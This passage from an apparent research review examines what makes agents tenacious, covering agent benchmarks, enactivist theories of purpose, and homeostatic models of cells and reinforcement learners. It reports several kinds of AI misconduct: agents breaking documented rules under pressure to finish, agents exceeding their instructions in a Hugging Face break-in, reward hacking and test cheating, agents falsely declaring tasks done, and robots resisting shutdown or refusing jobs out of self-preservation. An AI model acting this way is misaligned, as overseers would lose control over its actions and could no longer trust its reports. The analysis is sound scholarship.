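More recent models still stop early on long jobs. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models business workflows of increasing length. Some agents gave a final answer when they had met less than a quarter of the goals and still had over half of their tool calls left. These cases made up 2.4% of unsuccessful final answers on the shortest workflows and 54.0% on the longest. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a few of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, met only 34.1% of the goals in the longest workflows.

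*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that act on behalf of patients, similarly found that 71% of 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished while required work remained.

In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents build a whole software project from a description, GPT-5 tended to stop and ask whether it should proceed. It was much more persistent in *ImpossibleBench*, probably because failed tests showed that it had not finished.

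Some of these early stops happen because the agent wrongly believes it has succeeded, not because it lacks drive. *NL2Repo-Bench* suggests this explanation for the reasoning model Qwen3-Thinking, which declared itself finished early in 49.0% of tasks, apparently because it mistakenly believed it had checked its work. If so, improving such an agent's ability to check results would make it more tenacious without changing its drive.

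### Changing persistence without changing the goal

Developers can raise persistence on purpose. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained copies of one small model to imitate a stronger model's work at a command line. Every copy learned from the same recordings, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens depending on the copy.

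The copy trained on only the first 4,000 tokens tended to quit too soon. It recovered from an error and then succeeded in 61 attempts, compared with 82 for the 12,000-token copy. The 16,000-token copy made only one more such recovery than the 12,000-token copy, solved fewer distinct tasks (26 instead of 29), and took more steps when it succeeded, so Dang and colleagues describe it as over-persistent. The later parts of the recordings taught skills as well as persistence, so this experiment doesn't fully separate the two.

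An instruction can change how persistently a model pursues a goal without changing the model. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave agents jobs that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule, such as releasing software without the required approval. In one condition, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to finish the job and sent up to six reminders when it tried to stop. Across four models, rule-breaking rose from 29.2% to 58.3%. For the three open models, a simulated user who kept asking the agent to justify its actions reduced the rate from 68.8% to 41.7%.

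The same team made a similar comparison with 12 open models in *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). The instruction and reminders raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41, and violations of rules in internal documents rose from 32.2% to 43.6%. Half of the additional violations came before any reminder, so the opening instructions were often enough to cause them. Under the same pressure, the violation rate for these rules varied widely between models, from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b.

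In both experiments, each model had the same abilities with and without the pressure to finish. When the stopping rule changed, the agents worked longer and broke more rules. Neither experiment measured how many different routes an agent tried, so some of the extra tool calls may have been repeats.

### A more exact claim

These cases suggest that optimization power alone doesn't make a system tenacious. Tenacity depends on how well the system can search, how much of that ability it applies to the goal, and the goal's scope and stopping rule. The maze robot could fail to take the 12-move detour because it looks only 10 moves ahead, because it uses its computing time for something else, or because T is worth only 10 points. Search ability is still essential for difficult obstacles. The data assistant kept trying, sending the same query 254 times, but it did not find another route.

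The claim would be circular if "effort" meant trying many routes, so researchers have to measure effort on tasks without setbacks and then see whether it predicts behaviour after a setback. The blocks experiments offer some early support. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that used more of their ability on the four main tasks were also more inclined to rebuild a fallen tower.

Goal origin could act through each of these factors. A body that needs constant upkeep might use up some of a system's search ability, or it might push the system to learn more about its surroundings. The effect on effort is easier to predict. Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that his imagined robot, which can overheat, might ask whether a task could wait until tomorrow. Such a robot would pursue other people's tasks less tenaciously, even if it were extremely tenacious about staying intact.

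A goal's origin could also affect its scope. An organism never finishes staying alive, but it can satisfy particular needs, such as thirst, for a time. Researchers also study this pattern in artificial agents. A coffee errand may stay small partly because a person's other needs compete for the same time and energy. If so, origin would partly explain Mitchell's example after all.

But a designer could give a machine an open-ended goal, a penalty for effort or a list of competing aims without giving it anything to lose. If that machine behaved like the living system, the goal's origin would matter only as one way of producing these features. To show that origin has its own effect, researchers would have to compare two systems with equal search ability, equal effort on unobstructed tasks and goals of equal scope, and find that the one with the self-grounded goal still tries more routes when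 blocked.

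## The enactivist case that only self-maintaining systems have real purposes

Enactivists have the most detailed explanation of how a goal could belong to a system itself. Their argument starts from the chemistry of a living cell and concludes that only systems that keep themselves in existence have real purposes. Writers who accept this argument disagree about whether such purposes change what a system does when something blocks its way.

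### Why feedback is not enough

The founders of cybernetics proposed in 1943 that purposeful behaviour is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A homing torpedo, for example, compares its heading with the direction of the target and steers to reduce the difference. In 1966 the philosopher Hans Jonas objected that sensing and steering are not enough for purpose, because nothing in the torpedo cares whether it hits. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese and Ziemke, 2009) builds its account of purpose on this objection.

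Jonas found the difference between a torpedo and an organism in how they exist. A torpedo exists whether or not its steering is on, but an organism exists only while it keeps itself alive, so it has something to lose by stopping. Froese and Ziemke call this way of existing "being by doing". An animal whose metabolism has stopped is no longer a living thing, whereas a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot.

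On this view, engineers cannot supply the missing concern by adding a motive as another input. Froese and Ziemke discuss a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. These inputs affect what the robot does, but Froese and Ziemke regard talk of its desire to drink as a metaphor at best, because the inputs only make the link between its sensors and motors more complicated.

### From self-production to purpose

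Jonas's argument goes back to Immanuel Kant, who called an organism a "natural purpose" because it is both cause and effect of itself. A tree's parts serve one another, as a watch's do, but they also produce one another, whereas a watchmaker has to make the parts of a watch. Kant doubted that natural science could explain natural purposes. In 2002 Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela linked his idea to autopoiesis, a theory that describes this mutual production as a network of chemical processes.

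Jaeger describes the circle in a single cell. Metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins work only if they fold into the right shapes, which requires tightly regulated conditions inside the cell. Those conditions depend on what the membrane lets in and out, and the membrane is made of those fats and folded proteins. No part of the circle could last long without the others.

The derivation of purpose then goes as follows:

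1. A cell produces its own parts and boundary.
2. It would fall apart without this activity.
3. Some events therefore help the activity to continue, and others hinder it.
4. The helpful events are good for the cell and the others are bad for it, whatever an observer thinks.
5. A cell that seeks the good events and avoids the bad ones is pursuing a purpose of its own.

Chemistry supports the argument up to the point about helping and hindering. Critics attack the step of calling an event good or bad for the cell, which adds a value to a description of causes. Froese and Ziemke concede that strict logic does not establish that the cell has its own perspective. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

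Jonas called the organism's situation "needful freedom". An organism is free of any particular matter, since it keeps its form while food replaces the material in its body. But it needs this exchange, because it dies if the exchange stops. A robot's designer fixes its identity by arranging its parts, and the robot can remain what it is without replacing them.

### Why a cell also needs adaptivity

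Autopoiesis alone gives a crude standard of good and bad. A system either produces itself or it doesn't, so every event that doesn't destroy it counts as equally good. By this standard, a slowly starving cell would have no more reason to act than a well-fed one. Ezequiel Di Paolo identified this problem in 2005 and proposed adaptivity to solve it.

His definition begins with the range of conditions that a system can survive. An adaptive system can, at least in some circumstances, detect that it is drifting toward the edge of this range and change course before it gets there. Let $x$ be its distance from the edge and $v$ the rate at which $x$ is changing. If $v$ is negative and stays the same, the time left is

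$$t = \frac{x}{-v}$$

Suppose a cell dies when its sugar store reaches zero. It has 30 units, burns 5 a minute, and drifts into water that has no sugar for ten minutes. At that rate, it dies after six minutes. An adaptive cell might respond after two minutes, when it has 20 units left, by cutting its use to 2 units a minute. It would then use 16 units over the remaining eight minutes and survive with 4 left.

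According to Froese and Ziemke, this cell only has to monitor how much effort it takes to stay within its limits, without representing its surroundings. Events can now be better or worse for it by degrees, depending on how fast they push it toward or away from those limits.

A cell also has to keep regulating itself because self-production has conflicting requirements. According to Quanta Magazine's account of Di Paolo's argument, a cell must be open to its environment to take in matter and energy, but must close itself off to remain distinct from it. The membrane balances these requirements, and the right balance changes from moment to moment.

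Froese and Ziemke argue that adaptivity doesn't produce purpose without self-production. Bourgine and Stewart had imagined a robot that moves around a table and has to avoid both standing still and falling off. They were willing to call it cognitive because it satisfies a condition for staying viable. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could also require the robot to stay on the left half of the table. Crossing the middle would then count as failure, although it would make no difference to the robot.

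Adaptivity is similar to tenacity about staying alive, but weaker. Di Paolo's definition requires a system to respond to a dangerous trend, but not to have a second response if the first fails. The cell in the example would die in a longer famine, having done nothing but burn sugar more slowly. Froese and Ziemke acknowledge a related problem that David Kirsh raised about robots without internal models. The same failure can need different remedies in different situations, so the failure alone doesn't indicate what to try next. They offer adaptivity as a step toward a solution, while on the optimization view the missing ability is search.

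### How particular goals arise

Staying alive is a very general goal, and most behaviour aims at something more specific. Barandiaran and Rama try to explain where the specific goals come from, starting with habits. A habit maintains itself because each repetition strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the next one likely. A single habit, they say, is more like a parasite than a self, but a large web of interdependent habits forms an identity that needs upkeep of its own.

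Barandiaran and Rama define goals as constraints on this web. A constraint works like a slope, which makes some paths easier than others for any ball on it, rather than like one ball hitting another. They add that the surface is elastic, so the ball reshapes the slopes as it rolls, and that a goal disappears from the landscape once the system has reached it. They need this last feature because an ordinary slope leads to wherever the ball stops. If that were always the goal, no system could fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death.

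Goals also serve wider goals, the widest being to maintain the whole web of goals. Barandiaran and Rama imagine a party guest who wants ginger ale and looks in the fridge, the pantry, a shop and a café. The guest wants the drink partly for comfort and company. If all four places have run out, the guest can sensibly give up on ginger ale and pursue those wider goals in another way, perhaps with iced tea.

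The account predicts that a system will readily abandon a goal that has good substitutes and hold on longest to goals near the top, which have few or none. An assistant whose only instruction is to obtain a refund has no higher goal to fall back on. But this pattern comes from how the goals are arranged, and a programmer could give a planner the same arrangement. Barandiaran and Rama would call that planner goal-directed but not purposeful, because its goals don't ultimately serve its own upkeep.

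### Whether concern for survival follows

The most damaging criticism comes from people who accept autopoiesis. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, compare enactivism with the older autopoietic theory of Humberto Maturana, which treats life as a natural process like any other, with no purposes or values. They point out that nobody thinks a candle flame burns wax in order to go on existing, or that it values oxygen. They ask what entitles enactivists to say such things about bacteria.

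Enactivists usually answer with the example of a bacterium swimming toward sugar. Its sensing and movement form a loop, each affecting the other. Sugar is food only in relation to the bacterium's metabolism, so enactivists conclude that the bacterium turns a neutral chemical environment into one where some things matter. Villalobos and Ward accept this description of the loop but deny that meaning follows from it. Autopoietic theory describes the same loop without appealing to purposes.

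They also find a tension within enactivism. Enactivists emphasize that the loop of sensing and moving has no natural beginning or end, so saying that it starts with the stimulus or the movement is just a convenient description. It is hard to see how such a loop could, by itself, make the organism the one that aims and the sugar its target.

Concern for survival faces the same difficulty. A cell will die unless it keeps working, but it doesn't follow that the cell cares about surviving. The candle flame also depends on its own activity, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. An enactivist can reply that a flame doesn't build its own boundary or correct changes that threaten it. Those are real differences in organization, but they don't obviously show that the cell cares whether it survives.

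Villalobos and Ward leave open the possibility that enactivists could defend purpose on other grounds. One candidate, used by Jonas and by Froese and Ziemke, is that people know from their own experience what it is like to be alive and have concerns. That may be a good reason to attribute concern to a dog, but it is a much weaker reason to attribute it to a bacterium.

This objection has little bearing on the question about tenacity. Even if "purpose" is the wrong word, organisms depend on their own activity, unlike today's software. That difference could still affect persistence, and four claims suggest how.

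| Claim | What it implies when a route is blocked |
|---|---|
| Machines have no goals of their own | Nothing, without a further premise |
| Assigned goals hold only in well-defined worlds | Machines lose their way when the problem is vague or new |
| Self-preservation must be the core goal | A system that cares about itself abandons other people's tasks sooner |
| Nothing is relevant to a machine itself | Machines keep going, but by routes that defeat the point of the task |

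### Machines have no goals of their own

Jaeger argues that every algorithm acts on behalf of someone else. People supply its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on, even when training is so indirect that the objective is hard to see. An algorithm also spends no energy on staying in existence. Its owners can store it, erase it and load it again without affecting how well it works.

In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, Harvey (2024) agrees that AI research has overwhelmingly produced tools with no motivations of their own. He suggests that human users may be entirely to blame for any risk of robots taking over, because "the robots could not care less".

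Even if all of this is true, we can't infer from it how many routes a machine will try. The maze planner went round the wall even though it had no stake in reaching its target. Froese and Ziemke, whose own aim is to understand natural minds, allow that the lack of real purpose might not matter to engineers. Barandiaran and Rama also distinguish purpose from goal-directed behaviour, which artefacts can have.

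Harvey's conclusion about risk also assumes that a tool without motivations will go no further than its users intend. The people who built and deployed the agents that broke into Hugging Face may well deserve the blame, but the agents still went far beyond their instructions, despite their indifference.

Froese and Ziemke do connect self-production with persistence in one argument about damage. A thermostat protects the temperature of a room but has no way to protect itself. A self-producing system continually rebuilds its regulating parts, so it should be able to keep working after damage that would disable an ordinary machine. They call this "holistic robustness".

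This is a good reason to expect living things to be hard to stop. However, the advantage comes from self-repair, and a self-repairing machine might have the same advantage in pursuing an assigned goal. A delivery robot that could regrow its wheels would deliver parcels more tenaciously. Froese and Ziemke would probably deny that anyone could build such a robot by direct design or artificial evolution alone. They think designers can only create conditions in which a self-producing agent forms itself, a challenge they call the hard problem of enactive AI. If they are right, self-repair of this depth and self-grounded goals will occur together, and it will be hard to tell which causes the extra persistence.

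### Assigned goals hold only in small worlds

Jaeger's claim that algorithms operate in small worlds and organisms in large ones has clearer consequences for behaviour. He borrows the term "small world" from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, someone has already specified every variable and rule, as in chess. A large world contains problems that nobody has defined, and its information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading.

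Jaeger argues that to search for a solution, a system has to limit the search to things that might be relevant. Working out what might be relevant also requires a limited search, and so on without end. In his view, an organism escapes this regress because its need to stay alive makes some things matter from the start. Even a bacterium can distinguish food from poison. An algorithm has no needs, so it can only work within a frame that people have given it.

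Jaeger therefore expects algorithms to beat people at chess, scheduling and long proofs, and to fail at tasks that require common sense, reframing the problem or responding to misleading information. This view implies that a machine pursuing a goal will find detours around obstacles only as long as its designers' description of the problem covers those detours.

The prediction is correct for the maze planner, which cannot open a door that its map shows as a wall. It fits language model agents less well, since the assistants in the refund test and the agents in the Hugging Face break-in found routes that nobody had listed for them.

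Jaeger could reply that these routes were already implicit in the models' training text, since he argues that a language model finds things only among the correlations in its data. Even if he is right, a small world that contains most of what people have written leaves a model plenty of room to pursue a goal persistently. For his claim to remain testable, Jaeger has to specify where such a world ends.

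Researchers could look for the edge by making tasks less and less like anything in the training data. They might invent an institution with unfamiliar rules, block the obvious way of getting something from it, and count the workable alternatives that agents and people each find. Jaeger's view would gain support if the agents' count collapsed at some point while people's fell gradually. Some existing failures look like early signs of such an edge. The ExploitGym agents, for instance, spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, a serious mistake about what was relevant.

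But living things also make mistakes of this kind. Fabre's digger wasp, which had as much at stake as any animal, repeated the same routine forty times. Barandiaran and Rama mention migratory birds that keep flying to a breeding ground after climate change has ruined it.

Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a well-known error that infants make. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and a baby of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby reaches for A. Babies often repeat the error for five to seven trials. Barandiaran and Rama explain that the habit of reaching for A overrides the short-term memory of seeing the toy at B.

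The classic form of the error disappears at around 12 months. A baby's need to stay alive is no greater at 13 months than at 10, so it cannot explain the improvement. Memory and control of movement do develop over those months, roughly as the optimization view would predict. Barandiaran and Rama could answer that the baby's web of habits, and so its sensorimotor identity, develops too. Even so, having purposes of one's own is clearly not enough to prevent blind repetition.

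*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) presents a more practical version of the claim. It identifies vulnerability and mortality as two conditions of living in the physical world. Vulnerability means that damage to a system's body makes it harder for the system to maintain itself. The paper warns that agents that never face these conditions may be badly equipped to maintain themselves in open-ended environments.

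This is plausible, but it could be true simply because an agent that has never experienced damage in training has had no chance to learn how to avoid it. Engineers could supply that experience by breaking a simulated robot's legs at random while it learns an assigned task. A fair test of goal origin would therefore give both kinds of agent the same experience of damage, but let the damage threaten the existence of only one kind.

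### Self-preservation has to be the core goal

Hinton treats self-preservation as a subgoal that AI systems will derive on their own. In her Quanta essay, Gefter concludes that the enactive approach instead makes self-preservation the core goal, on which everything else depends.

Di Paolo used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since it might refuse to go to Mars and tell them to go instead. Gefter adds that a language model with real autonomy would sometimes stop responding to save its resources, and that companies would find it much less useful than the models they have.

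The maze robot can show what this implies. Its target is worth 20 points and the route takes 12 moves, so the trip has a net value of 8. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the motor burns out just before the robot arrives. For a robot that values only the assigned target, the trip is still worth

$$0.99 \times 20 - 12 = 7.8$$

so it goes. Now suppose that another robot also values its own continued existence at 1,000 points. The risk costs it a further $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ points, which brings the total to −2.2, and it refuses.

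If the target is instead the second robot's only source of power, reaching it preserves something worth 1,000 points, so the robot would accept a detour of nearly 990 moves at the same risk. Self-grounding therefore makes the robot less tenacious about assigned goals, which it abandons at the first sign of danger, and more tenacious about whatever keeps it running.

Di Paolo would probably object that a number typed in by a designer is not the same as caring. He may be right, but the number is enough to produce both the refusal and the enormous detour, so the behaviour could not reveal which kind of goal caused it.

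The claim that self-preservation can't be a subgoal is best read as a claim about what counts as caring. A planner protects itself only so that it can do its job, so it would stop protecting itself once the job was done, whereas a system that cared about existing would continue.

Organisms do not always put survival first. Jaeger notes that they sometimes die for their offspring or relatives, and that human suicide is another exception. In Barandiaran and Rama's account, the highest goal of behaviour is to maintain a whole way of acting, which can include being a good teacher or parent. That would help explain why a person might risk death for a child or a cause. It also weakens the prediction that a system with its own purposes will refuse dangerous work, because the work might be part of its identity.

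Other writers expect self-grounded goals to make machines harder to stop. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract that develops ideas from Daniel Dennett and the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, argues that a system with "genuine skin in the game" is more likely to fight for its goals, while a system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool and easier to shut down safely. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini regards strong biological-style agency as a nearer threat than superintelligence and thinks it could appear in digital systems that are not especially intelligent.

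These predictions are compatible with Di Paolo's if we distinguish the robot's own goals from the jobs people give it. A robot that would refuse to go to Mars might also resist anyone who tried to dismantle it. Whether it accepted a particular job would depend on how the job affected its upkeep. Di Paolo's imagined robot, for example, might accept a task that kept up its skills and refuse one that made it overheat.

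The comparison with tools is less convincing, because even an indifferent planner can have a reason to resist shutdown while its task is unfinished.

### Nothing is relevant to the machine itself

The remaining claim is about how a system pursues its goal. Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* begins with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got his wish, so his food and family turned to gold too. Cannon describes this as the difference between solving the problem and solving the relevant problem.

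According to Cannon, most researchers try to close this gap by stating the objective better, assuming that what is relevant will follow from the right statement. Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should remain uncertain about what people want, and learn it from their behaviour, is a subtler form of the same approach, because it makes learning what people want the machine's objective. Enactivism instead holds that what is relevant depends on the kind of being that faces the problem, because a living thing notices whatever bears on its own survival.

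Cannon concludes that similar beings will tend to share values, and that the way to make an AI system share human values is to make it as similar to humans as possible. Such a system would have a body, live in physical and social surroundings, extend its abilities with tools, and depend on its own activity to survive. Cannon admits that this guarantees nothing, since humans are very similar to one another and have still built nuclear weapons. This approach could also lose the advantages of a tireless machine, much as Gefter expects.

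Cannon does not discuss reward hacking, but the argument extends to it. Neither the race nor the fires mattered to the boat that circled a lagoon for points. GenProg, the program-repair system, had no use for a sorted list, so it made no difference to GenProg that the list was empty. On this reading, machines can be extremely tenacious about a stated objective, but they often pursue it in ways that defeat its purpose because they have no stake of their own.

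An organism could not survive using some loopholes. An animal that found a way to switch off its hunger without eating, for example, would starve. The simulated agents in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* learned to reset their needs instead of solving their task, and this did not destroy them.

*Desire homuncularism* makes a related point about how a system's goals are built. A company's goal of making a profit stays the same when an employee leaves, and someone could fake its satisfaction by altering figures in a spreadsheet. A volunteer club's goals come from what its members want, so someone would have to fool each member separately to fake their satisfaction. If an organism's purposes come in the same way from parts with simple needs of their own, their satisfaction should also be harder to fake. This might make a self-grounded goal more resistant to loopholes than a single score.

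But this protects only what matters to the system. People are self-maintaining systems, and they still use birth control, which is a loophole from the standpoint of reproduction. A self-maintaining robot might similarly take great care of its motors but ignore what its owner meant by a clean kitchen.

A simpler explanation of loopholes is that the stated objective differs from the intended one and a strong optimizer finds the difference. Pan and colleagues saw larger networks exploit flawed rewards that smaller ones had not. Lack of a stake cannot explain that change, because none of the networks had anything at stake. In *ImpossibleBench*, a stricter prompt almost ended GPT-5's cheating on one set of puzzles. The prompt gave the model no needs of its own, so a system can sometimes take account of what is relevant to other people without anything being relevant to itself. The same prompt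 worked much less well on harder repair tasks, which leaves some room for Cannon's worry.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by giving a self-maintaining agent and an ordinary one the same task with two loopholes. Using one would damage the agent, while using the other would spoil the result only for the designer. If Cannon's account of relevance is right, the self-maintaining agent should avoid the loophole that damages it, even without a penalty in its score. It would have no such reason to avoid the other one.

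## Experiments with agents that must keep themselves going

Some researchers have built artificial agents whose behaviour depends on keeping internal variables, such as energy or neural activity, within safe limits. These agents come closer than the language model agents to having goals that arise from their own upkeep, although a programmer still sets the limits.

### Ashby's second feedback loop

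The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the basic idea in *Design for a Brain* (1952). He used the term "essential variables" for quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive, such as body temperature. In his terminology, an ultrastable system has two feedback loops. It uses the first to sense and act on its surroundings with fixed settings. The second operates only when an essential variable goes outside its limits. It then changes the settings at random until some combination brings the variable back.

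Suppose a robot follows a painted line by correcting half of its sideways error at each step. If someone swaps its left and right sensors, it steers the wrong way, and the error grows by half at each step. An error of 10 cm becomes 114 cm after six steps. With Ashby's second loop, the robot draws a new correction factor at random from −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 whenever it is more than 100 cm from the line and still moving away. Either negative factor compensates for the swap and halves the error at each step, so the robot needs two draws on average.

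Ultrastability is therefore a kind of blind run-time search, because the robot has no model of its sensors and cannot work out what went wrong. Ashby's demonstration machine, the homeostat, had four linked units with 25 settings each, which makes 390,625 combinations. If few of them work, a random search can take a very long time.

### Robots that recovered from inverted vision

Di Paolo's *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000) applied Ashby's idea to simulated robots that steer toward lights. A neural network controlled each robot, and each neuron had a range of acceptable activity. When a neuron's activity left this range, its connections began to change. Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to select networks that could reach one light after another while keeping their neurons within range. He then swapped left and right in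 the robots' vision.

At first the robots could no longer find the lights. In most cases this also pushed neurons out of range, which set off changes in their connections. After a long period of failure, the robots adapted and steered toward the lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes in the strength of their sensors and motors. Di Paolo called the results promising but preliminary.

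The robots probably recovered because of how he had selected them. The evolutionary score favoured networks that sought light and kept their neurons stable, so the two tended to go together. Inverting the robots' vision disrupted both. The connections then kept changing until the neurons were stable again, and light-seeking tended to return with stability.

This counts as tenacity in a single robot, but the lights did not feed the robots or serve them in any other way. The second loop responded only to neural activity, so if a robot's neurons had settled down while it circled in the dark, the loop would have made no further changes.

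The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an internal need matters. A similar robot could be built whose connections change whenever it goes too long without reaching a light. It would have a second feedback loop but only an assigned goal, and it might recover just as well or better. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, returned to these models while asking what could make a robot's dealings with the world meaningful to the robot. He discussed whether habits could form an identity of their own, beyond the body's.

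### Cells that follow their own metabolism

*E. coli* bacteria swim in straight runs, separated by tumbles that point them in a random new direction. In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler reported that they swim toward some chemicals they cannot digest and ignore some that they can. Most researchers concluded that metabolism builds the swimming machinery but does not affect where the bacteria swim. Later experiments on *E. coli* and other species found cases in which it does.

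Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, simulated cells that have no receptors for detecting food outside them and steer by metabolism alone. (Chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals.) Each cell contains a catalyst that turns food into more of itself and decays if food runs out. The more catalyst a cell contains, the more often it tumbles. A well-fed cell tumbles so often that it stays roughly where it is, while a starving cell wanders at random until it comes across food.

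Egbert and colleagues put 100 of these cells in a square world and changed what it contained.

| What the world contained | What the cells did |
|---|---|
| Food concentrated in one place | Gathered there |
| The same food, plus a different food everywhere | Mostly stayed where they were |
| Two foods, then a chemical that made one of them useless | Left the useless food and kept gathering at the other |
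| Food everywhere, then a toxin in one area | Moved away from the toxin |
| A food that cells can use only after absorbing another substance | Gathered at the food only after absorbing the substance |

The cells that left the useless food gave up one target but kept pursuing the goal it had served. A cell that steers only by receptors would probably keep going back, much as the maze robot with a typed-in value kept returning to an unplugged charging station. Egbert and colleagues argued for this contrast but did not simulate it. They also imagined two chemicals that are poisonous separately but nourishing together. Their cells would respond correctly to the chemicals both apart and together, whereas a cell with receptors would first have to evolve special machinery. *Behavioral metabolution*, by the same three researchers, similarly argues that metabolism lets a cell evaluate a new chemical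 immediately.

Egbert (2013) then compared the two kinds of steering directly in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*. In this simpler model, a cell dies if the products of its metabolism run out and bursts if it has too many. Egbert tuned each of four strategies to survive as well as possible and started each in many combinations of food level and metabolic state.

- The metabolism-independent strategy moves toward a fixed level of food.
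- The basic metabolism-based strategy seeks more food when metabolic products are low and less when they are high.
- Another metabolism-based strategy responds to how fast the products are rising or falling.
- The combined strategy tracks the rate of change when products are low and the food level when they are high.

The metabolism-independent cells survived more of the starting conditions than the basic metabolism-based ones. Cells that tracked the rate of change did better than either, and those that used the combined strategy did best. Egbert explains that the right move depends on both the food outside the cell and its metabolism, and each basic strategy ignores one of them. For example, a cell that responds only to its metabolism may keep seeking food until it has so much that it cannot avoid bursting. Different model settings could change the ranking of the basic strategies, and Egbert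 concluded that neither kind of steering is clearly superior.

All four kinds of cell would die if their metabolism failed. This matters for the argument about goal origin because Egbert varied the information that guided behaviour but kept the stakes the same. His results show that feedback from a cell's own condition is useful but can be a poor guide by itself. In *Integrating behavior and autopoiesis* (2009), Egbert and Di Paolo had used an earlier model to reach the related conclusion that behaviour guided by the success of self-production has limitations that a partly separate behavioural system can avoid.

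### Reward as the relief of a need

The simulated cells do not learn. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined bodily needs with reinforcement learning. They describe the body by a list of variables $h_i$, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal level or set point $h_i^*$. The agent's drive $D$ measures how far the body is from its set points, and its reward is the fall in drive:

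$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}, \qquad r = D(\text{before}) - D(\text{after})$$

With a single variable, and with $n = 2$ and $m = 1$, drive is the squared distance from the set point. If the set point for energy is 10, raising energy from 6 to 7 reduces the drive from $4^2 = 16$ to $3^2 = 9$ and earns 7 points. Raising it from 9 to 10 earns only 1 point. The table compares this with an ordinary reward that gives 4 points for every unit, however much energy the agent already has.

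| Change in energy | Homeostatic reward | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 6 to 7 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 to 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 to 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 9 to 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 to 11 | −1 | 4 |

Starting from 6, both agents earn 16 points for the first four units. If collecting each unit subtracts 2 points for effort, the homeostatic agent collects three units and stops, while the agent with the constant reward never has a reason to stop. The boat that circled a lagoon for points had this second kind of reward. Like a satisficer, the homeostatic agent stops when it has enough, but it loses reward if it goes past the set point, and it starts again when its energy runs down.

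An obstacle can reverse the comparison. If a blocked road raises the penalty to 6 points per unit, the agent with the constant reward gives up, because each unit is worth only 4. The homeostatic agent still makes the trip when its energy is 6. If it fails and its energy falls to 2, the next unit is worth 15, so it will accept an even longer detour. Real animals show a similar pattern. In experiments where each reward takes more work than the last, hungrier rats keep going longer before they quit. These experiments measure effort on only one way of getting the reward, so they do not show whether hungry rats try more alternatives.

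Needs can also make an agent give up sooner, because they compete. With $n = 4$ and $m = 2$, the drive for a single need is still the squared distance, but several needs interact. A meal that raises energy from 6 to 7 is worth 7 points if nothing else is wrong. If the agent is also 5 units short of water, the same meal is worth

$$\sqrt{4^4 + 5^4} - \sqrt{3^4 + 5^4} \approx 29.7 - 26.6 = 3.1$$

How tenaciously the agent seeks food therefore depends on how thirsty it is. Keramati and Gutkin point out that people don't play chess when they are hungry.

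They also proved that maximizing this reward keeps the body stable, but only if the agent discounts the future, giving later rewards less weight. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the initial drive minus the final drive. An agent would earn 16 points by going straight from 6 to 10, and the same total by starving down to 1 first and then recovering, since $-65 + 81 = 16$. If it multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay, the direct path still earns 16, while the dangerous one earns $-65 + 0.9 \times 81 = 7.9$.

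Homeostatic reinforcement learning can use existing learning methods. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* keeps the standard objective, the discounted sum of future rewards, and changes only how the agent calculates each reward. As in the maze example, the agent uses the same method to pursue a different value.

### A thirsty animal that missed the new route

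Keramati and Gutkin modelled an older animal experiment that comes unusually close to testing tenacity. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then made the green key useless and provided a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube for the other.

The first group soon switched to the yellow key and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. The second group also stopped pecking the green key but never switched to the yellow one, although pecking it would have relieved their thirst. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by supposing that animals estimate how much a drink will help from its taste and feel, so the learning system assigns no value to water that bypasses the mouth, even though it meets the need.

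All these animals had a self-grounded need and had lost the old route to water. Only those that could detect the benefit of the new route persisted. A need gives an animal a reason to look for alternatives, but the animal still has to recognize one when it finds it.

The same kind of estimate can also mislead an animal. Animals seek saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy, and Keramati and Gutkin attribute this to a taste-based estimate that is too high. An animal that depends on its own metabolism can therefore still pursue a signal that doesn't match its needs. It would starve on saccharin alone, but it can eat a lot of saccharin as long as it also eats enough other food.

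The model reproduced the behaviour of both groups of thirsty animals. Its simulated agents had no bodies, and their set point was a number the researchers had chosen.

### Keeping options open

A set point for energy or water is easy for a designer to write, which makes it look like an assigned goal. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, look for a value that depends less on the designer. They propose empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. In a state $s$, it is

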